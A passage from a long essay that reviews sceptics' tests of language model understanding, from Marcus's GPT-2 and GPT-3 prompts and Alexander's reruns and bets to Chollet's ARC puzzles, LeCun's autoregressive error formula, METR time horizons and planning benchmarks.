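Lupyan finds it hard to believe that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting. This is not a strong reply, because Bender and Koller had predicted that people would find meaning in a machine's words. They noted that users had grown attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Lupyan's better argument is that people use language to do things, such as working out what others are thinking or persuading them to act. We can check whether a model does these things without first deciding who supplies the meaning.

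Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, agree with Lupyan that language models have learned to use language. They argue that training on strings does not limit a model to representing strings, just as learning to speak from sounds does not limit people to representing sounds. They cite experiments in which researchers find grammatical structure inside a model and alter it to see how the output changes. These experiments are a good answer to critics who say that models learn only which words tend to occur together, but a weaker one to Bender and Koller, who accepted in 2020 that models learn a good deal of grammar but denied that they connect words to the world.

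Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, accepts that the models lack such a connection but argues that it doesn't matter. To use the word "justice" correctly, he says, a model only has to master its relations to words like "law", "fairness" and "crime". This is more convincing for "justice" than for "coconut", because advice about a catapult has to be right about how heavy coconuts are, and a model can learn that from text only if the text is accurate. Michael warned in 2020 that a model trained on text has no basis for treating true statements differently from others, because the text also contains common beliefs and things people merely like to report.

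## Tests that sceptics set for later models

A few months before Bender and Koller tried their prompts on GPT-2, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a longer list of its mistakes. He and other sceptics kept setting such questions for newer models, and other people reran the old questions. The models usually did better the second time. How much that proves depends on who chose the questions, who marked the answers, and whether anyone had said beforehand what would count as a pass.

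### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of short stories and let it continue them. When the narrator put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. When the narrator left some keys in a pub and went home, GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but had someone from Mykonos speaking Creole and someone from Hamburg speaking English.

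Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, which developed GPT-2, had said that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". A person who reads about the trophies keeps track of the objects and what happens to them with a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and change. Marcus thought GPT-2 had no such model. This is a claim about functional understanding, so people can test it.

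Marcus also treated GPT-2 as an experiment on John Locke's view that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, because the model had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with no built-in grammar or notion of space, time or objects. He wrote that "so far it has failed", and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

### The questions for GPT-3

GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis (a computer scientist who helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge) gave six examples of its mistakes. They argued that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean and learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". They wrote that the additional training data "has helped, but only a bit".

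In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander put the same six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He reported the results in *My Bet*:

| Prompt | Continuation in 2020 | Continuation in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You accidentally add grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it | You die | You take a sip to see if it tastes all right |
| Your dining table is wider than the doorway | You saw the door in half and remove the top | You take the legs off the table |
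| A lawyer's suit is stained, but his bathing suit is clean | He wears the bathing suit to court | He wears it, but has excuses ready because it is not normal court attire |
| Your clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Penny says not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" |
| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and someone founds a cremation association | The ash makes the lemonade more bitter |

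Alexander counted four right answers and gave half a point for the answer about the lawyer, for a score of 4.5 out of 6. He also reran nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is.

Some of the remaining errors were arguably not errors. The model still continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander noted that Americans rarely tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model produced "English". Similarly, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post about an earlier rerun, reports that GPT-3 handled all the GPT-2 questions its author had tried. The prompt said that the person answering was Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly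 even when the questions are silly.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence in 2020. They knew that GPT-3 would call the grape juice safe if the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered "safe" as one of two options, but they objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but a weaker reason to doubt that it had the relevant information. If GPT-3 had only word associations that lead from "you drink it" to death, it is not obvious why a better description of the task should help.

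### Marcus and Davis's reply

Marcus and Davis answered Alexander several times. In early 2023 they set out their objections in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

They first objected that six examples are far too few to measure improvement. One surprising success or failure may be interesting in itself, but comparing two flawed systems requires many more examples.

Alexander had also retested only prompts that the earlier version failed, so the test could detect improvement but not decline. Because GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next, even the same model would have answered some of those prompts correctly on a second try.

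To avoid this bias, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their whole original list, including the prompts GPT-3 had passed:

| Year | Tests | Right | Wrong | Flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2020 figures cover about 80 prompts, most of them run at two settings. Davis and Marcus found some decline. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered "seven" in 2020 but answered "5" in 2022. Davis and Marcus agreed that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but concluded that its score had risen only slightly.

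Their rerun was a better test than Alexander's, but it was still small. If we treat the answers as independent, samples of this size could easily show a gain of five points by chance, whether the true improvement was zero or fifteen points. Marking also required judgement. When a restaurant forgot to bring a soup spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, and for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork.

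The percentages also don't show how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use. Marcus and Davis published every prompt and result in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), but they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped those that a text game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well. They said this made the totals essentially meaningless.

Their remaining objection was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Once a critic publishes a question, the next model may train on it. Their example was GPT-3 passing a well-known test of whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Thousands of articles describe that test, and a version of GPT made mistakes when the story involved a bookmark instead of a toy.

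*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raises the more direct suspicion that someone had corrected one of GPT-3's answers by hand. GPT-3 had once given rambling explanations of a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but a new version gave the same sensible answer every time. Davis and Marcus found that the new version's answers varied less in general, which would also explain the repetition.

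Alexander checked for contamination by testing a similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that anyone had added Marcus's examples by hand. He reported too few of these variants to rule contamination out, and OpenAI did not publish its training data.

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model answered all 15 of these questions correctly. Readers immediately raised contamination again. One replied that the web pages containing Marcus's prompts mostly gave the wrong continuations, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. This is a good argument against copying as the explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on corrected answers. Another reader had reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

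### Why Alexander declined a bet

Marcus accepted that later models were more likely to get any given question right, but in *What does it mean when an AI fails* he argued that there had been "zero qualitative change" because the models still lacked a world model. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

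Alexander turned this offer down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win. The offer was a real prediction with a time limit, but it set no failure rate. Two people searching for a day could find many mistakes in a model that was wrong half the time or in one that was wrong once in a thousand attempts, so the result would not have shown which kind of model GPT-4 was.

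Alexander also disputed Marcus's use of GPT-2's failures to judge the method. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and GPT-3 reasoned better. A very rough equivalent for the human brain, which Alexander called "irresponsible", is 100 trillion. He did not see how failures in two much smaller networks could show that a network of that size would fail. Marcus had repeated a mistake that Papert found in Dreyfus, drawing a conclusion about a whole class of machines from the small ones that existed. Alexander's argument removes a reason for pessimism but does not show that scale would be enough. He put his own confidence that it would be enough at close to 50 per cent.

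Then he gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, and she presumably failed in different ways. But nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world, or that she would still make them at fifteen.

Alexander also gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old. "Embarrassing" is vague, but the comparison with a child at least suggests a way to check the forecast.

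The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that every larger model would avoid the blunders of the last one. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he added that even if they did, it would not show that human language works like GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence. That may be true, since a machine can get the same answers in a different way. But if the disappearance of the blunders would not count against his view on either point, the blunders were never strong evidence for it.

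Around early 2023, Marcus wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that his goalposts had not moved. This is fair, because he had been saying since 2019 that language models lacked world models. But he had not said how many of his questions a model would have to answer before he changed his mind.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, who had earlier written about chess and Google Translate, tested GPT-3 with his colleague David Bender by asking it nonsensical questions. He described the results in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay in *The Economist*. GPT-3 wrote that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017, that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Andromeda galaxy would break into infinitely many parts if someone dropped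 a grain of salt on it.

Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. He used its bad answers as evidence that it was not conscious, whereas most of the arguments considered so far infer a missing capability from a missing mental property.

He took failure on his questions to show that a machine lacked concepts, but a machine that passed might still lack consciousness. He wrote that a future system that combined language with vision and action might learn to recognize absurd questions, but "that still wouldn't amount to consciousness". In his view, consciousness also requires a system to know itself as well as a person does. This position is consistent, but it means the questions tested whether GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense, not whether it was conscious.

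GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions to some extent if the prompt gave it a way to reject them. The discussion under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* describes several reruns in which the prompt included an instruction to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected questions such as how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation. Hofstadter's prompts had not offered this option, and one commenter compared GPT-3 to a student who assumes that every exam question has an answer.

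The reruns also found that GPT-3 was bad at telling sensible questions from nonsense. It answered "yo be real" to two sensible questions with obscure answers: who President Harding's great-grandparents were, and how large a house the writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. When a prompt also offered "don't know" as a reply, GPT-3 used it for the house question and still rejected a question about connecting a mercury thermometer to a laptop. It also answered "don't know" when asked how many chromosomes a ginkgo has. With an earlier prompt it had answered 40, but the correct number is 24.

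A commenter objected more generally that telling GPT-3 to expect nonsense makes the task much easier. If one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense, being 80 per cent sure that a particular question is nonsense requires evidence about 40,000 times as likely for a nonsense question as for a sensible one. If the prompt raises the starting probability to one in three, the evidence need only be 8 times as likely. A crude cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same question, might then be enough. The numbers are only illustrative, but the objection is sound. Hofstadter had tested whether GPT-3 would notice nonsense without a warning, and the reruns were an easier test.

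By the end of 2022 this objection mattered less. According to the same discussion, ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special instructions, although it still made things up at other times. His essay had been public for months by then, so contamination is possible here too. A commenter also pointed out that one of the questions, which asked for the record for walking across the English Channel, had an answer, because an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

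### Hofstadter changes his mind

In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He now thought they might become more intelligent than people very soon, perhaps in five years or twenty. He found this terrifying because it suggested that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned".

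He did not attribute the change to his nonsense questions. He described a series of surprises, from Deep Blue and the Go programs to translation and poetry. One surprise bore directly on his theory of the mind. Language models process each word in one direction, from the first layer of the network to the last, and he had never thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. (Commenters pointed out that a model reads its own earlier output before it produces the next word, which adds a kind of loop.)

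Hofstadter had also changed his view of machine consciousness, though less definitely. He felt that something in the newest models "merits the word 'I'", and worried that machines might already be starting to deserve it. A year earlier he had thought this was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to that estimate.

Hofstadter still disliked the models after he revised his opinion of their abilities. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes a later essay in which he called models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were filling the world with fakery. His change of mind is evidence about his earlier forecasts, which he now thought had been far too slow, but it does not prove that the models understand anything.

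### The bet on image generators

Alexander had written *My Bet* because he had just agreed to a more precise wager. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could make attractive pictures but often mixed up prompts that described several objects and how they were related. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader called Vitor disagreed because he thought the task needed "an actual internal world model" and that the lack of one was "the very heart of the issue". He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

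They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best available model and generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern Branwen would decide.

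Three months later Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He had used Google's Imagen, which did not produce pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected that some of the pictures he had accepted were wrong in the details, and he withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the pictures and that Branwen had ruled in his favour.

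The early dispute shows why the bet's terms were useful. Alexander wanted to believe he had won, just as a critic who publishes a list of errors usually wants the model to fail. But the terms required every detail to be right, so his readers could show that he had not won yet by pointing to the bell or the key. If he and Vitor had only agreed that image generators would "understand" prompts by 2025, they could have argued about it for years.

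The result is limited in other ways. The bet required only one correct picture in ten, which is far from reliable, and the prompts had been public for three years. Alexander predicted in the full title of his first post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, that size would solve the problem. The result doesn't show that size alone did so, because GPT-4o produced images by a different method from DALL-E 2's, and the terms did not mention methods. Vitor could also maintain that the task needs a world model and that GPT-4o had acquired one, but he can't maintain that the problem was as hard as general intelligence unless he thinks GPT-4o had that too.

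### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test that depends much less on a few examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. By this definition, AlphaZero's billions of training positions count against it, however well it plays.

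Unlike the people who discounted chess after Deep Blue won, Chollet gave his reason in advance and built a test on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has irregular green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black squares that an outline completely encloses turn yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap stay black. Most people see the rule quickly, but a program that has learned only to put yellow near green will get the puzzle wrong.

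Solving the puzzles requires no vocabulary, and no knowledge of the world beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private, so memorizing the published ones should not be enough. Because everyone attempts the same set, scores can also fall from one model to the next, a change that Alexander's rerun could not detect.

For years the test was very hard for language models. In 2024 GPT-4o, a far larger model than GPT-2, still solved only about 5 per cent of the puzzles. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also thought it supported part of his earlier scepticism, because training larger versions of the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have produced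 it. Those models' low scores suggest he was right about this, although nobody trained one large enough to be sure.

He did not think o3 had general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that the next version of the test might bring its score below 30 per cent, while a smart person would get over 95. This was a risky prediction, and the first half came true easily. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released two harder versions:

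| Test | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids with more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. In the earlier versions, a model could use any amount of computation on a puzzle and still get full marks.

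OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the 62.7 per cent in the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of during a game. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with earlier models, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do when its developers choose the setup. The higher score doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model rather than the software.

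Chollet changes the test each time a model catches up, which a critic could call moving the goalposts, but the old scores stand and anyone can see how long each version lasted. He also wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single score can meet that condition, and one new task of this kind would show that it has not been met. The foundation did not claim that Astra's scores amounted to general intelligence.

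## Next-word prediction and long chains of reasoning

Most of the questions in these tests have short answers. Yann LeCun, who had doubted that text could teach a model what happens to an object on a moving table, argued that language models would also fail at long answers. The models are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and add it to the text from which they predict the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, lets e be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

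P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001 per word rather than per token, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 words has a 0.0045 per cent chance. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces posts in which he wrote that training could make e smaller, but that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

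LeCun started from how the models produce text, whereas most of the critics so far started from a mental property that machines lack. He derived a formula that people can compare with results. But the formula assumes that e stays the same throughout the answer, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. LeCun stated the independence assumption himself: MCnad reports in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?* that he was "assuming independence of errors".

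The assumption about repair matters most. If a model with an error rate of 0.001 noticed and fixed 99 per cent of its errors, the rate of lasting errors would be 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 words would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. LeCun could reply that his e counts only fatal errors, because an answer that corrects its own slip is still correct. That would answer the objection, but nobody would then have a reason to think that e is anywhere near 0.001.

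The assumption that e is constant is also doubtful, since many words in a long answer are easy to get right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses one error rate for key tokens and another for the rest. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with an error rate of one in a thousand, and the rest have a rate of one in a million, the whole answer will be correct about 90 per cent of the time. The chance of success still falls exponentially, but mainly with the number of key tokens rather than the total number.

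*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* discusses a more practical version of the argument. In this version, a model would need a huge collection of its own mistakes with human-written corrections to learn to recover from them, and this collection "is unlikely to ever exist". Reinforcement learning later made such a collection unnecessary, because a model can produce its own mistakes and an automatic check can show which attempts recovered from them.

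### Adding up a long list

The same formula has a more hopeful reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would barely show the difference between them.

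Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumptions behind the formula. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, all but the smallest almost always got the first step right. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

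The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history led to lower accuracy at turn 100, even in very large models that were almost perfect after a history with no errors. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, which is worse than the independent errors LeCun had assumed.

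Reasoning models did not have this problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum each model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that had to answer directly managed no more than six.

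If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected them, its score would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. The rate per token would be lower still if each step took several tokens. Keeping a running total is much simpler than most long tasks, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 was equally reliable on other tasks. But GPT-5 is autoregressive, and LeCun gave no reason in his argument to expect its error rate to be too high for answers of this length.

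### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on more realistic work. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run code and use other tools. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time, based on a curve fitted to its results. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

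In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that something like LeCun's formula fitted the early results quite well. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task. The 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data were.

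Exponential decay is therefore compatible with rapid progress. Ord's model has the same mathematical form as LeCun's, but the failure rate halved every seven months. LeCun's argument holds only if the rate stays high, and the formula doesn't imply that it will.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a parameter k that lets the failure rate change with the length of the task. When k is 1, the rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton estimated that k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50 per cent horizon:

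| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |

According to this analysis, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant error rate would predict, but worse on short ones. Ord warns that the length of task they can complete 99 per cent of the time is "deeply uncertain". It is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

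The falling rate may also come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance for a hard one, with equal numbers of each. It will complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks, rather than the 25 per cent expected if every task had a 50 per cent chance each hour. Yet its failure rate never changes within a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual horizon curves cannot rule out an explanation like this, or even a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Zhao found some evidence of a rising rate for five models in METR's repeated runs, but this evidence rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify.

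Repeated runs also show that random errors, equally likely at every point in a task, cannot explain most failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. GPT-5's success depended much more on which task it got than LeCun's picture suggests.

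METR gives several reasons for caution about its figures. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to check. METR (2026) also found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The longest estimates are the least certain. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of older models less.

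METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

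Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the horizons are a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company, at 80 per cent success, are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. That is a good objection to extrapolating the chart, but it doesn't support LeCun's argument, which should apply to long answers of every kind, including software.

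### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues made a smaller claim based on next-word prediction, and their argument was more successful. They asked what errors to expect from a system that learned by predicting internet text. They predicted that it would do better when the task is common and when the question and the correct answer are likely pieces of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant to the answer.

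One test used a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, so a person applying the rule letter by letter would have no reason to find one message harder than another. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

The following year, McCoy and colleagues tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

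McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict which of two similar problems a model would do worse on. Their prediction did not depend on whether the model understood ciphers, and it set no limit on how well a later model could decode them, so it still held after scores improved greatly.

### Stacking blocks

LeCun also writes in his slides that language models "can't plan their answer", citing as evidence *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, a 2022 paper by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and two colleagues. The paper introduced tests based on Blocksworld, a standard problem in AI. A model reads how some blocks are stacked and must list moves that produce a different arrangement. The model can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. A program then checks whether the plan works.

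In a 2023 follow-up, GPT-4 solved about 34 per cent of 600 such problems. The researchers then renamed the actions and relations, so that the model had to "attack" and "overcome" objects instead of picking up and stacking blocks. The logic was the same, so a conventional planning program would do equally well, but GPT-4's score fell to about 4 per cent. This was strong evidence that GPT-4 lacked functional understanding of the problem and relied heavily on familiar words.

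In 2024 Kambhampati and other colleagues went further and argued that autoregressive language models cannot plan by themselves. They proposed that a language model should suggest plans and a separate program should check them, which was sensible advice given the scores. But that September, Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. It solved only about 24 per cent of a set of larger problems, with up to 20 blocks.

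The title of that paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, treats "large reasoning models" as a separate kind of system. This is partly justified, since o1 had a lot of additional training. But o1 also writes one token at a time, so if the original claim was about autoregressive models, o1 is a counterexample on the smaller problems. If the claim covered only models without such training, it was much less useful for predicting what the next model would do.

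Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp repeated the comparison with newer models and harder problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They compared the models with LAMA, a well-known conventional planner, on tasks from an international planning competition. The newer models planned much better than earlier ones, and GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. When the researchers made the wording unfamiliar by disguising the names, all the language models did worse, as McCoy's work would lead us to expect, although the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found.

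### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail when problems become complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

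Models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they could have written much more. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

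Sinha and colleagues think this is a failure to carry out a plan, because the models start on the right plan and follow it for many moves. LeCun's formula applies here because the test counts a solution as wrong if it contains a single illegal move. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right will complete 77 per cent of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves) but only 36 per cent of ten-disk puzzles. It will almost never complete a fifteen-disk puzzle (32,767 moves), so a score of zero on that puzzle would not be evidence that the model could not reason.

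Execution errors don't explain all of the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needed 11. The Apple team suggested that the river puzzle might be rarer in the training data. The drop in written reasoning also needs another explanation, such as a model stopping early when it predicts that the list of moves will be too long.

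Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But its claim that some of the river puzzles have no solution was correct. Under the rules, six or more pairs of people can't all cross in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to generate the moves for fifteen disks. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could work through all 32,767 moves themselves.

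In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles. Once they removed the impossible river puzzles, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them give the solution in stages, so limits on answer length were only part of the problem.

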